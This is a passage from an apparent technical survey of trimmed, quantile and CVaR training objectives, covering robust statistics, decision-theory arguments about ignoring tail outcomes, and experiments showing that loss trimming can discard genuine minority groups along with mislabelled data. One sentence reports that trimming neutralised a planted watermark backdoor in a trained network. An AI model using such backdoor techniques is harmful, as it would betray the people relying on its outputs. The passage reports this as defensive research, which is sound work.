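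Step 2 of the proof depends on the model being rigid. A flexible curve can pass through all 100 points, and Okuno and Yagishita find that neural networks can fit outliers even when trained with a robust loss. They restore the protection by penalizing sharp variation in the network's output. A network flexible enough to fit errors may also fit a real minority, but the penalty makes both harder to fit.

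### One dataset, two readings

No rule that works from the losses, however clever, can reliably keep a genuine minority and drop errors. In the earlier example, 95% of recorded values are 0 and 5% are 10. Assume that the model can recognise the 5% from their inputs. The correct value might be 0 for everyone, with the 5% recorded wrongly, or there might be two genuine groups. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any given model has the same losses in both, and the rule must treat the 5% the same way.

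Let $v$ be the prediction for the 5%. Its true loss is $v^2$ if their records are errors and $(v-10)^2$ if they are genuine. Predicting 0 gives a loss of 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, and predicting 10 reverses these. Predicting 5 gives a loss of 25 in both cases, and no $v$ keeps both losses below 25. Collecting a million more records in the same way would not help, because they would show the same split of 95% to 5%.

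Even knowing how much of the data is bad does not help. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which every case has an error score of 0 or 1, half the observed scores are 0, and 20% of the data are contaminated. Half the clean scores are 0 if the contaminated cases look like the clean ones, but only three eighths are if every contaminated score is 0. Wang concludes that the observed scores alone cannot determine how well the clean cases are doing.

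Errors are often scattered while members of a minority resemble one another, but errors can also have a pattern. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, put wrong labels on 30% of a set of handwritten digits. A network trained on all the data got 91% of test images right when the wrong labels were random, but 81% when all the wrong labels within a class were the same. Members of a minority can also differ from one another. People with rare conditions, for example, may have little in common. Using these patterns to tell a minority from errors therefore requires an assumption about how errors arise, and that assumption has to come from outside the data.

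### What breaks the tie

Repeated measurements of the same thing can show whether an unusual value is an error. Rousseeuw and Hubert give five measurements of one length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28. One object cannot be ten times as long on the fourth attempt, so somebody misplaced a decimal point. If the five numbers were the lengths of five different objects, 63.1 could be correct. Repeating a measurement also doesn't reveal an error that the instrument makes in the same way every time.

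A model of the noise can distinguish a minority from bad data if its assumptions are true. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of images, independently of one another and of what the images show. The chance that ten near-identical images all have wrong labels is then $0.05^{10}$, about one in ten trillion, so a cluster of ten that contradicts the majority is almost certainly genuine. This calculation fails if one annotator misunderstood the instructions, because that person could mislabel all ten images in the same way.

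Trusted samples, meaning cases that someone has checked, are more direct. Wang notes that 29 successes in 29 independent checks establish a rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. If reviewers pick 29 of the suspicious cases at random and find every one genuine, they can conclude with the same confidence that at least 90% of the suspicious cases are genuine. The 29 have to come from the suspicious cases, because a random 29 from the whole dataset would include only one or two members of a group that makes up 5% of it.

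Group labels show whether the high losses fall on a recognisable set of people, and they let the designer measure that group's loss separately, but they don't show whether the group's records are right. A hospital with a faulty scanner would also have high losses as a group, and the designer should repair its patients' records before fitting the model to them.

The statisticians who developed trimming meant for analysts to investigate outlying points, not just discard them. Rousseeuw recommended running least squares alongside least median of squares and examining the points responsible when the two disagree. Rousseeuw and Hubert write that flagging atypical points is "not the end of the analysis", and that the next step is to find out why they are atypical. That is easy with a dataset of 47 stars, but there may be nobody to do it in automated training on millions of examples.

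### Iterative trimmed loss minimisation

Finding the exact trimmed optimum is slow. Bertsimas and Mazumder needed up to two hours to prove that they had the best solution to the related quantile problem with 500 points. Shen and Sanghavi use an approximation that works with almost any model:

1. Train on all the data.
2. Compute the loss on every example and keep the share $\alpha$ with the lowest losses.
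3. Retrain on the kept examples, then return to step 2.

It relies on the observation that models in training tend to fit clean examples before bad ones, especially in the early rounds.

For linear models they prove a guarantee. Each clean output is a fixed linear function of the input, with parameters $\theta^\star$, plus some noise. Bad outputs can be anything, though the inputs must be correct. If the clean share is large enough, $\alpha$ is smaller than that share, and every large subset of the inputs is varied enough to determine the parameters, then with high probability

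$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^\star\|\le \tfrac12\,\|\theta_t-\theta^\star\|+\text{noise terms},$$

where $\theta_t$ is the estimate after round $t$. The distance to the truth at least halves each round until the noise terms dominate. These do not vanish as the dataset grows, so the method gets close to $\theta^\star$ without converging to it exactly.

The assumption of a single $\theta^\star$ is the one that matters for minorities. Everyone whose output follows a different rule counts as a bad example by definition, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them.

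A companion theorem replaces the single rule with several groups, each with its own parameters. The method approaches one group's parameters if that group's share of the data exceeds $\alpha$ and training starts close enough to them, and it treats all the other groups as corruption. At $\alpha=0.9$, the group must make up more than 90% of the data. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, groups of 55% and 45% are both large enough, and the starting point determines which one the method fits. Starting from a fit to all the data favours the larger group. With an 80–20 split and similar inputs in both groups, that fit is the weighted average of the two sets of parameters, which is four times closer to the majority's than to the minority's.

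Shen and Sanghavi also tried the method on a network that generates images. They trained it on an unlabeled mix of 80% handwritten digits and 20% pictures of clothing. With ordinary training, the network generated both kinds of image. With trimming, the share of digits among the kept examples was 77% after the first round, slightly below the original 80%, but reached 100% by the fifth. The pictures of clothing were bad data only because the researchers wanted digits, and someone who wanted both would consider the same result a failure.

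Trimming helps a lot when the discarded examples are errors. On a standard set of small photographs in which 30% of labels were systematically wrong, it raised test accuracy from 73% to 87%, compared with 91% for training on the clean examples alone. In a planted attack, a small watermark made the network give the attacker's chosen answer 97.5% of the time after ordinary training and 0.1% of the time after trimming. With 40% of labels wrong, trimming came within about three percentage points of two rival methods that had 1,000 and 5,000 trusted examples. Trusted examples add little in such a test because the researchers created the errors themselves, and low loss was a good sign of a correct label.

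### What trimming costs the clean data

Wang's analysis quantifies the harm trimming does when it removes some clean data. It concerns conformal prediction, which gives each prediction a range wide enough to contain the true value in, say, 90% of cases. The method sets the width from a quantile of the model's errors on a separate calibration sample. Practitioners often use an anomaly score to delete suspicious points from that sample first.

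Let $p$ be the share of clean cases that survive the deletion. Let $F_{\text{keep}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{drop}}(t)$ be the shares of retained and discarded clean cases with an error of at most $t$. The distribution over all clean cases is $F=pF_{\text{keep}}+(1-p)F_{\text{drop}}$, and subtracting it from $F_{\text{keep}}$ gives

$$\max_t|F_{\text{keep}}(t)-F(t)|=(1-p)\,\max_t|F_{\text{keep}}(t)-F_{\text{drop}}(t)|.$$

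The distortion is the share of clean cases discarded, multiplied by the largest difference between the retained and discarded clean cases. By this measure, discarding clean cases at random causes no distortion, while discarding those with the largest errors causes the most.

Suppose the anomaly score removes an entire group of genuine cases, 15% of the clean data, whose errors are all larger than everyone else's. A 90% range computed before the deletion contains the true value for everyone in the majority and a third of the group. One computed afterwards contains it for 90% of the majority and nobody in the group, so overall coverage falls to 76.5%. The formula gives a distortion of 15 percentage points, slightly more than the actual drop of 13.5.

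Trimming can do far less harm when contamination is easy to recognise. In one of Wang's simulations, 20% of the calibration data came from a distant cluster, and without trimming the ranges covered 87.1% of clean cases instead of 90%. Trimming that removed 5% of the clean cases raised coverage to 88.6%. A looser threshold that removed 1% of them raised it to 89.5%, because it still removed nearly all the contamination.

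Trimming does much less when the two sources overlap. Wang also used US census records, with Californians as the target and residents of Texas, New York and Florida as the contamination. Trimming with three common anomaly scores kept about 95% of each group, so the contaminated share stayed the same and coverage barely changed. The records treated as contamination were accurate descriptions of real people.

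### When the objective chases errors

Putting the weight on the highest losses relies on the opposite assumption, that the tail is genuine. Typing errors therefore distort CVaR much more than the mean, as in the two-group example. Agulló Antolín and colleagues make a related criticism of boosting, which concentrates on the cases a classifier gets wrong and, they argue, often produces a more complicated rule that does worse on new data.

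An objective that is supposed to protect a minority can also hurt it by fitting errors in the data. Suppose 90% of records have a correct value of 0, 5% have a correct value of 10, and the other 5% are typing errors at 1,000. The model gives every record the same prediction.

| Objective | Best prediction | Loss of the genuine 5% |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 5% | 500 | 240,100 |
| Mean | 50.5 | 1,640 |
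| 10%-trimmed mean | 0 | 100 |
| 5%-trimmed mean | 0.53 | 90 |

Here the minority does best under trimming, even when the trimmed fraction is large enough to include the minority. It does slightly better still when the trimmed fraction matches the share of errors. Some methods, such as DORO, discard the very highest losses and then give extra weight to the highest of those that remain. This works only if the errors have higher losses than the minority. If the typing errors were at 5 instead of 1,000, the highest 5% of losses would belong to the minority, and the 5%-trimmed mean would discard the minority and keep the errors.

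## Arguments in decision theory for and against ignoring the tail

Bad data are one reason to ignore the highest losses, but some economists and philosophers defend ignoring extreme outcomes even when nobody doubts the facts. Their theories are about choosing between uncertain options, and they usually score outcomes by utility, which is higher for better outcomes. The worst outcomes are therefore at the low end, so minimising the 90% quantile of losses corresponds to maximising the 10% quantile of utility.

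### Choosing by rank alone

Under the standard theory, people should maximise expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. This requires a numerical scale, and the choice of scale can change which option has the higher average. Suppose treatment A has a fair result for everyone, while treatment B has a good result for 60% of patients and a poor one for 40%. If poor, fair and good score 1, 2 and 3, B has the higher average, 2.2 against 2. If fair scores 2.5 instead, A has the higher average, although the order of the three results is the same.

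*Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) proposed judging each option by a fixed quantile of its utility, and proved that the choice then depends only on the order of the outcomes. Someone who maximises the median picks B under both scales, and someone who maximises the 10% quantile picks A under both. A quantile training objective likewise depends only on the order of the losses. In the two-group example, the 90% quantile objective gives $w=0$ with either squared or absolute errors, while the mean gives $w=0.5$ with squared errors and $w=0$ with absolute errors.

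Manski offered no axioms, meaning basic principles from which the rule follows. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, showed that three are enough to single out the quantiles:

1. Ordinal covariance: rescaling the outcomes without changing their order rescales the score in the same way.
2. Monotonicity: if one distribution is at least as likely as another to exceed every level, its score is at least as high.
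3. Upper semicontinuity, a technical condition that rules out certain sudden jumps in the score.

Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, needed only a slightly stronger version of the first. Let $R$ be a score that depends only on the distribution of an outcome $X$. If

$$R(\phi(X))=\phi(R(X))$$

for every continuous function $\phi$ that never decreases, then $R$ is a quantile. The mean fails this test. If $X$ is 0 or 10 with equal probability, its mean is 5, but the mean of its square is 50 instead of 25.

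Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, derives both the quantile a person maximizes and their beliefs about probabilities from their choices. Four of the five axioms are fairly modest. They require the person to rank all options consistently, to prefer some options to others, and to keep the same judgement about which of two events is more likely when outcomes elsewhere change. They also require that events can be divided finely enough to measure their probabilities. The central axiom, pivotal monotonicity, is much stronger. It requires every option to have a pivotal event whose outcome settles the choice. Other outcomes can then change without affecting the choice, as long as those better than the pivotal outcome do not become worse than it and those worse do not become better. Rostek describes this as "pick a typical outcome and discard the tails".

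### Why the same property hides severity

The axiom that frees the rule from a numerical scale also makes it blind to the size of the losses in the tail. Suppose a model's losses $X$ have the score $R(X)=q$. Leave every loss up to $q$ alone and multiply the excess above $q$ by 1,000:

$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\le q,\\ q+1000\,(x-q) & \text{if } x>q.\end{cases}$$

This function is continuous and increasing, so the axiom applies, and $R(\phi(X))=\phi(q)=q$. The tail is far worse, but the score is the same. Replacing 1,000 with any other positive number gives the same result. The only way to avoid this while using ranks alone is to set $q$ at the highest loss, but the score then does not reflect how the model does on any other input.

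*An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) uses an axiom called locality, under which the score a rule assigns to a distribution stays the same if the distribution changes only above or only below that score. Under mild assumptions, locality characterises a wider family of rules that includes the ordinary quantiles.

Manski noted that someone who maximises a quantile is "unconcerned with the shapes" of the distribution on either side of it, and so is indifferent between options that most people would rank. He suggested breaking ties with a second quantile, then a third, but this helps only when there is a tie. If one model's loss has a 90% quantile of 1.00 and a 99% quantile of 5, and another's has 0.99 and 5,000, the second model still ranks higher because its 90% quantile is lower.

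Whether this matters depends on what the designer knows. Rostek's best cases for the rule are outcomes with an order but no natural distances, such as careers, school grades and online ratings, and policies for people whose utilities nobody can measure. She advises against the rule wherever the spread of outcomes is a concern. A designer who knows that one error is a thousand times as harmful as another would lose that information by using the rule.

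Insensitivity to extremes also makes manipulation harder, much as it limits the damage from planted data. In one of Rostek's examples, a planner asks citizens how dense a road network should be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and builds it to the average density they report. If there are ten citizens and their true preferences are spread evenly over the scale, someone who wants 0.48 should report 0.30 to bring the expected average there. If the planner uses the median instead, nobody gains by exaggerating. In Rostek's simulations, the median also gives higher average welfare for every population size.

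### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Philosophers reached a similar idea from a different problem, in which a very unlikely outcome is so large that it dominates the average. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days of life in exchange for a little money. Even if there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is honest, the offer is worth a million happy days on average. If the victim still refuses, the stranger can promise more. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) describes a theory as fanatical if it always prefers some tiny chance of a large enough gain to a sure thing, and calls this preference extremely counterintuitive.

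Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise they will very probably end up poor from paying for unlikely bets that they never win. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the proposal to Nicolaus Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize is $2^n$ dollars after $n$ flips. Each possible value of $n$ adds $2^{-n}\times 2^n=1$ dollar to the average prize, so the average is infinite. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day. At that threshold only the first 13 flips count, and the game is worth about $13. Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion makes it worth about $50.

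Kosonen examines several versions of this idea. The one closest to a trimmed objective is tail discounting, which orders the outcomes from worst to best, drops a small fixed probability at each end, and takes the expected utility of the rest. It uses the full expected utility only to break ties. Tail discounting is thus a trimmed mean with both ends removed, whereas a trimmed training objective removes only the bad end and so is never higher than the mean loss.

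A training objective that ignores 10% of outcomes also exceeds Buffon's threshold by a factor of a thousand and Monton's by a factor of 200 trillion. Someone can accept the Pascal's mugging argument for ignoring tiny probabilities and still think it reckless to ignore one outcome in ten.

Discounting tiny probabilities does not completely remove the original problem. Kosonen points out that a chance just above the threshold can still outweigh any sure gain if the prize is large enough. Trimmed fits have the same weakness just past their breakdown point. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who exclude improbable states become indifferent, below the threshold, between risking a bad outcome and taking the same risk of a much worse one. This indifference stops the mugger from winning by raising the offer, but it also prevents people from responding when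 a real danger becomes more severe.

### Small risks that add up

Risks that seem negligible one at a time can make harm almost certain together. Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Suppose 18,000 people are present and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hit by the falling bullet. Each person's risk is half of Buffon's threshold, so each can ignore it and enjoy a few seconds of excitement. The shot then seems to be good for everyone. But one bullet can hit only one person in this example, so the individual chances add up exactly:

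$$18{,}000\times\frac{1}{20{,}000}=0.9.$$

There is a 90% chance that the bullet hits somebody.

Ignored risks also accumulate over repeated choices, and much faster when the ignored fraction is large. Someone who ignores a 5% chance of disaster in each of 100 independent choices has a 99.4% chance of at least one disaster ($1-0.95^{100}$).

The main reply, which Kosonen attributes to Smith and Monton, is that people should evaluate similar choices together. The person with the gun should then consider the probability that the bullet hits anyone, which is 90% and far too high to ignore. Kosonen accepts that this means giving up the popular principle that an option which is better for each person, given the risks, must be better overall.

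A drawback of judging choices together is that the right action can depend on whether other people, perhaps far away, face similar choices. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. The operators should all fire if they consider their chances together, but an operator with the only system on Earth should still do nothing.

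For a trained model, the reply undermines the case for ignoring the tail. A model that fails badly on 5% of inputs will fail about 50,000 times in a million uses, so the number of failures is predictable when all those uses are considered together, as in the reply. The remaining argument for trimming is that the high losses may be errors in the data.

### How the grouping of cases changes the result

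Dividing the possibilities more finely can push the probability of each one below a threshold. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If the top prize is $20,000, every outcome has a probability of 1 in 20,002, about half of Buffon's threshold. Someone who ignores every outcome below that threshold has nothing left to evaluate, although the game pays almost $10,000 on average.

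Tail discounting solves this version of the problem. It removes about two outcomes at each end and leaves the value almost unchanged. Quantile and trimmed objectives also avoid the problem, because they depend on the total share of inputs above the cut rather than on whether one particular loss is rare.

However, all of these rules depend on which cases one groups together. Suppose a model fails on 50 patients with a rare disease in a test set of 400. They make up 12.5% of the set, so the 90% quantile of the loss falls among the failures. If one adds 200 easy cases, the 50 patients make up only 8.3%, and the quantile falls among the successes, although no patient is better off. The mean loss also falls, but it still counts all 50 failures and rises if they become more serious.

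Kosonen gives a sharper version with gambles. Option A pays nothing. Option B is an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000, so A is clearly better. Each option is then mixed with a sure $1, so that the option comes up with 2% probability and the $1 with 98%. The mixture with A pays $1 with 98% probability and nothing with 2%. The mixture with B pays $1 with 99% probability and loses $1,000,000 with 1%. If tail discounting drops 1.5% of the probability at each end, the million-dollar loss disappears and the mixture with B is worth $1. The mixture with A still has a small chance of paying nothing and is worth slightly less, so the rule ranks the mixture with B higher.

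This breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse their order. A trader can exploit such reversals with a series of offers, called a money pump, that gets the person to pay for something they could have kept for free. Kosonen notes that judging similar choices together does not prevent this, and concludes that these problems make discounting much less plausible as a theory of rational choice. Its rivals also have serious problems. Capping utility, the counterpart of a capped loss, stops the mugger, but it implies that saving some very large number of lives for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number.

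### Diversification and the two-loan test

Finance researchers test risk measures against properties that a sensible measure ought to have. Artzner and co-authors (1999) proposed subadditivity, which says that the risk of two positions together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks:

$$\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y).$$

Two loans are enough to show a flaw in VaR, which is that the VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Each loan is for 100 and has an independent 4% chance of default, in which case the lender loses the full amount (ignoring interest). For one loan, VaR at the 95% level is zero, because the chance of any loss is only 4%. For both loans together, the chance of at least one default is $1-0.96^2=7.84\%$, so VaR is 100, even though the separate VaRs add up to zero.

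The table compares two ways of lending the same 200.

| Loans | Chance of losing 100 | Chance of losing 200 | VaR, 95% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to one borrower | 0 | 4% | 0 | 160 |
| 100 to each of two borrowers | 7.68% | 0.16% | 100 | 103.2 |

Diversifying raises VaR from 0 to 100, even though it cuts the chance of losing the full 200 by a factor of 25. CVaR falls from 160 to 103.2. A lender who wants a low VaR should put all the money in one place, provided that the chance of losing it stays below 5%. Similarly, a quantile objective favours a model that makes two serious errors on each of 4% of people over one that spreads the errors across nearly 8%.

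Rostek replies that the objection assumes what it needs to prove. In her view, it relies on something that matters to people who maximise averages, but people who judge options by a quantile have no reason to value diversification. The reply is consistent, but it defends the rule only for people who do not care how large the tail losses are. Rostek also notes that subadditivity may have no meaning when outcomes are not numbers. That is a fair point about grades or careers, but it does not help with loans or squared errors, where outcomes are numbers.

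### Scaling up a position that can lose

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, propose a test that concerns severity directly. A position $X$ is an amount of money that is positive for a gain and negative for a loss, and it is acceptable if its risk $\rho(X)$ is zero or less. A measure is sensitive to large losses if, for every position with some chance of a loss, there is a scale beyond which the position is always unacceptable:

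$$\Pr(X<0)>0\ \Longrightarrow\ \rho(\lambda X)>0\ \text{ for all sufficiently large } \lambda.$$

Small risks can pass the test, which requires only that the measure eventually change if a possible loss keeps growing without limit.

Scaling up a position does not always make its VaR or CVaR positive. Both measures change in proportion to the position's size, so if either starts at or below zero, it stays at or below zero however large the position becomes.

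| Position at scale $\lambda$ | VaR, 95% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $\lambda$ with 4% probability, otherwise nothing | 0 | $0.8\lambda$ |
| Lose $\lambda$ with 4% probability, otherwise gain $5\lambda$ | $-5\lambda$ | $-0.2\lambda$ |

For the position with no gains, VaR stays at zero whether the possible loss is one dollar or a billion, while CVaR is positive and grows in proportion to the loss. But when the rest of the outcomes are gains, CVaR fails as well, because the worst 5% of outcomes then consist of the 4% that are losses and another 1% that are large gains, which cancel the losses in the average. At a scale of one million, CVaR is −200,000, so by this measure the position is even more acceptable than before. Herdegen and colleagues object that the people who bear a bank's losses may have no share in its gains; for example, higher profits in the years when a bank survives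 do not make its depositors safer.

Some rules reject a gamble once it is large enough, even when it offers possible gains. Under the utility function $u(x)=1-e^{-x}$, each further unit of loss lowers utility by more than the last. A gamble with an even chance of gaining 1 or losing one third has an expected utility of about 0.12, so it is acceptable. At twice the size, its expected utility is about −0.04, and it stays negative at every larger size.

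CVaR passes the test when a position can only lose, because the average of the worst 5% of losses is at least as high as the average of all losses, which is positive whenever a loss is possible. Most training losses are of this kind. Squared error, for example, cannot fall below zero, so a perfect prediction on one input cannot offset an error on another. VaR fails even in this case, and so does the trimmed objective whenever the losses all fall within the ignored fraction.

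CVaR loses this protection if a designer applies it to the change in loss from an older model, because improvements then count as gains that can offset harms. Suppose a new model raises the loss by 1 on 4% of inputs and lowers it by 5 on all the others. The CVaR of the change over the worst 5% of inputs is −0.2, and it stays negative even if every change is a million times larger. If the designer applies CVaR to the new model's own losses instead, there are no gains to offset the large losses.

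## Experiments that discard high losses or aim at a quantile

Only experiments can show how much performance a trained model loses on the tail. To be useful here, an experiment has to report results for each group or class separately and compare them with those of a model trained on the mean loss over the same data.

### Trimming on data with known groups

Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) ran such a comparison in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, using logistic regression, which separates two classes with one straight boundary. One of their datasets was COMPAS, a set of 5,278 US criminal-justice records labeled by whether the person reoffended, with men and women as the groups. They flipped 10% of the training labels, choosing the flips that would hurt accuracy most, and tested on clean labels. They trained one model on all the data and another with Shen and Sanghavi's iterative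 trimming, which they gave the true share of clean labels.

Trimming raised accuracy from 0.503 to 0.536. To measure fairness, they used the equalized-odds gap,

$$\max_{z,\,y}\big|\Pr(\hat y=1\mid z,y)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid y)\big|,$$

where $z$ is the group, $y$ the true outcome and $\hat y$ the prediction. Among people with the same true outcome, it compares how often the model gives a positive prediction for one gender with how often it does so for everyone. Trimming raised the gap from 0.123 to 0.145, so the rate for one gender was up to 14.5 percentage points away from the overall rate.

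The likely reason is that the smallest of the four sets of records defined by label and gender had the highest average loss throughout training. A method that drops high losses therefore drops this set the most.

The increase is small, though, only slightly more than the variation of about 0.021 in the ordinary model's gap across five runs. Demographic parity, which compares the rates of positive predictions regardless of the true outcome, hardly changed (0.093 before and 0.094 after). Both classifiers were also barely better than chance. The evidence is stronger from the tests in which Roh and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels, where trimming made both measures worse.

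In the other three comparisons, trimming narrowed the equalized-odds gap. The synthetic data have 3,200 examples, and in half of the comparisons the flips target a single group.

| Data | Flipped labels | Gap, all data | Gap, trimmed | Gap, trimmed with group limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | any group | 0.123 | 0.145 | 0.044 |
| COMPAS | one group | 0.668 | 0.573 | 0.084 |
| Synthetic | any group | 0.557 | 0.424 | 0.064 |
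| Synthetic | one group | 0.405 | 0.315 | 0.040 |

Trimming can move the gap in either direction because it removes both wrong labels and correct ones. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 records, with 100 from a minority and 30 labeled wrongly, and the learner might drop 30 records. If all the wrong labels are in the minority and trimming removes them, the minority keeps 70 records, all correct. If all the wrong labels are in the majority, trimming might drop 10 of them along with 20 correct minority records that are hard to fit. The minority then keeps only 80 records and sees no improvement in label quality, since all its labels were already correct.

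This explains the results with targeted flips. In the synthetic data, the gap also narrowed when the flips could fall on any group, possibly because flips chosen to hurt accuracy need not be spread evenly across groups. Roh and colleagues do not report how many correct records each group lost or each group's error rate, so a narrower gap could mean that the worse-off group improved or that the better-off group got worse.

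### Limits on how far each group can be trimmed

Their repair still favors examples with low losses, but it limits each group's share of the examples selected for each label. After every pass through the data, it raises the share of whichever group has the higher loss. If a group has too few selected examples to fill its share, the method gives those examples more weight in training.

On COMPAS, this cut the gap from 0.145 to 0.044. Accuracy fell from 0.536 to 0.521, still above the 0.503 from ordinary training. A version that targets demographic parity did not reduce accuracy, with a gap of 0.025 and an accuracy of 0.544. On the synthetic data, accuracy rose from 0.716 to 0.727.

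Both parts of the repair matter. The COMPAS gap was 0.152 with only the limits on selection, no better than with plain trimming, and 0.110 with only the extra weight. So a group that has lost many examples may need more weight on the rest, as well as protection from further trimming.

The method needs to know each person's group, and the experiments gave it the true share of clean labels. Trusted data helped accuracy much more. A rival method with a clean validation set reached an accuracy of 0.620 on COMPAS, with a gap of 0.074. When its validation set was as noisy as the training data, its accuracy fell to 0.502.

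### Small-loss selection when classes differ in size

Researchers who work on noisy labels usually call this kind of trimming small-loss selection, which *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes as widely adopted. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results by class in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, which compares ten methods on seven sets of medical images. One of the ten methods is Co-teaching, the two-network method that Lee and co-authors showed to be a form of trimming. It drops a share of examples equal to the share of wrong labels, a figure the researchers supplied.

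Ma and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the training images in a set of about 10,000 skin images in seven classes, favouring wrong labels to which a trained network assigned higher probability. Co-teaching kept almost every correctly labelled image of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled image in two of the smaller classes, and its accuracy on those two classes was zero.

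In the largest class, correctly labelled images had clearly lower losses than mislabelled ones. But in the two abandoned classes, the correctly labelled images had higher losses than most mislabelled images, so the method discarded them and kept many of the mislabelled ones.

At this noise level, the failure was visible in overall accuracy, since Co-teaching classified 73.1% of test images correctly and ordinary training 80.0%. With 50% of labels wrong, Co-teaching had the higher overall accuracy, 65.7% against 55.4%, but it was still worse than ordinary training in most classes. Its advantage came from the largest class, so someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that trimming had fixed the problem.

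A second experiment changed the class sizes but kept the task the same. The images show nine types of tissue from bowel-cancer slides, with roughly equal numbers of each. With 20% of labels wrong, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. Ma and colleagues then removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest, with class sizes decreasing by a constant ratio. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy, 87.6% against 82.5%, but did worse than ordinary training on the minority classes.

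If each class is $100^{1/8}\approx1.78$ times as large as the next, the five smallest together make up about 9.5% of the images. A method that drops 20% of the images could discard all five classes and still have about half of that 20% left for errors.

Real labelling mistakes produced a similar pattern. Community health workers had graded diabetic eye disease in a set of eye photographs on a five-step scale, and experts supplied the correct grades for testing. Co-teaching matched ordinary training on the first three grades but failed completely on the last two, the severe and most advanced disease, where a missed diagnosis would matter most. Its overall accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training.

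### Looser rules for small classes

One response is to give small classes a looser cut-off. *CARE* (2026) explains that a single cut-off is unfair to them because a model is less confident about classes with few examples, and the cut-off treats low confidence as a sign of a wrong label. However, the paper notes that small classes typically have a higher share of wrong labels. Giving their examples more weight then amplifies the errors too.

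Ma and colleagues modified DivideMix, which uses losses to sort examples into clean and noisy, with cut-offs that vary with class size and two other changes to training. Its accuracy on the eye photographs rose from 41.1% to 50.7%. On two other sets with real labelling errors, its accuracy rose by 9 and 14 points but remained below that of ordinary training. They report only overall accuracy for the modified method, so it is unclear how much the small classes gained or which of the three changes helped.

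The same conflict appears in factory inspection, where a model learns what normal products look like from images that include a few defective ones. *TailedCore* (2025) found that an existing method that filters out unusual image patches removed rare products along with the defects, while another that selects for variety kept both. The paper instead identifies the rare products first, using a summary of the whole image that small local defects barely affect, and handles them separately. This assumes that a defect changes only part of an image, while a rare product changes all of it.

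Some methods use evidence beyond the size of the loss. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracks how the model's predictions for each example change during training. This recovered correctly labelled examples that small-loss selection had rejected, without admitting more mislabelled ones. Other methods replace suspicious labels instead of dropping the examples, but *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that existing correction methods do worse on small classes and can add new errors.

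### Pruning data by difficulty

A group can also disappear when every class has the same number of examples. Data pruning removes part of a training set to reduce the compute needed for training, usually after a short preliminary run that scores each example. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several scoring rules by worst-class as well as average accuracy.

One rule, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples for which the predicted probability of the correct label varies most during a preliminary training run. It arguably had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 equally large classes. But when it kept 10% of the data, it removed some classes entirely, and the classes it cut most were those on which a model trained on all the data had done worst. A plausible reason is that predictions for very hard examples stay wrong throughout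 the preliminary run, so the probability hardly varies and the rule cannot distinguish these examples from easy ones that the model gets right from the start.

Most of the other rules removed more from the easy classes, the reverse of trimming. Several of them improved the worst class only slightly over training on all the data, and Vysogorets and colleagues judge all of them poor on this measure. They recommend first deciding how much of each class to keep, keeping more of the classes with higher error rates, and then choosing examples at random within each class.

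### A quantile over environments

A designer can also take the quantile over whole sources of data, such as hospitals or cameras, instead of single inputs. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) call each source an environment and minimise the $\alpha$-quantile of the environments' average losses. At $\alpha=0.9$, the objective ignores the worst tenth of environments. The loss within each environment is still a mean, so a minority spread evenly across environments is neither ignored nor given extra weight.

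The environments beyond the quantile still have some influence, because the method smooths the distribution of losses before it reads off the quantile. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the losses $R_1,\dots,R_m$ of the $m$ training environments. If $\mu$ is their average, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $z_\alpha$ the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution, the score is

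$$\mu+z_\alpha\,\sigma.$$

At $\alpha=0.9$, $z_\alpha$ is 1.28, so a larger spread raises the score and the worst environments count more than the others. This smoothed quantile acts more like a penalty on the tail than like a quantile objective that ignores the tail.

Below the median the effect is perverse. At $\alpha=0.25$, $z_\alpha$ is −0.67. A small increase in $R_i$ changes the score in proportion to

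$$1+z_\alpha\,\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

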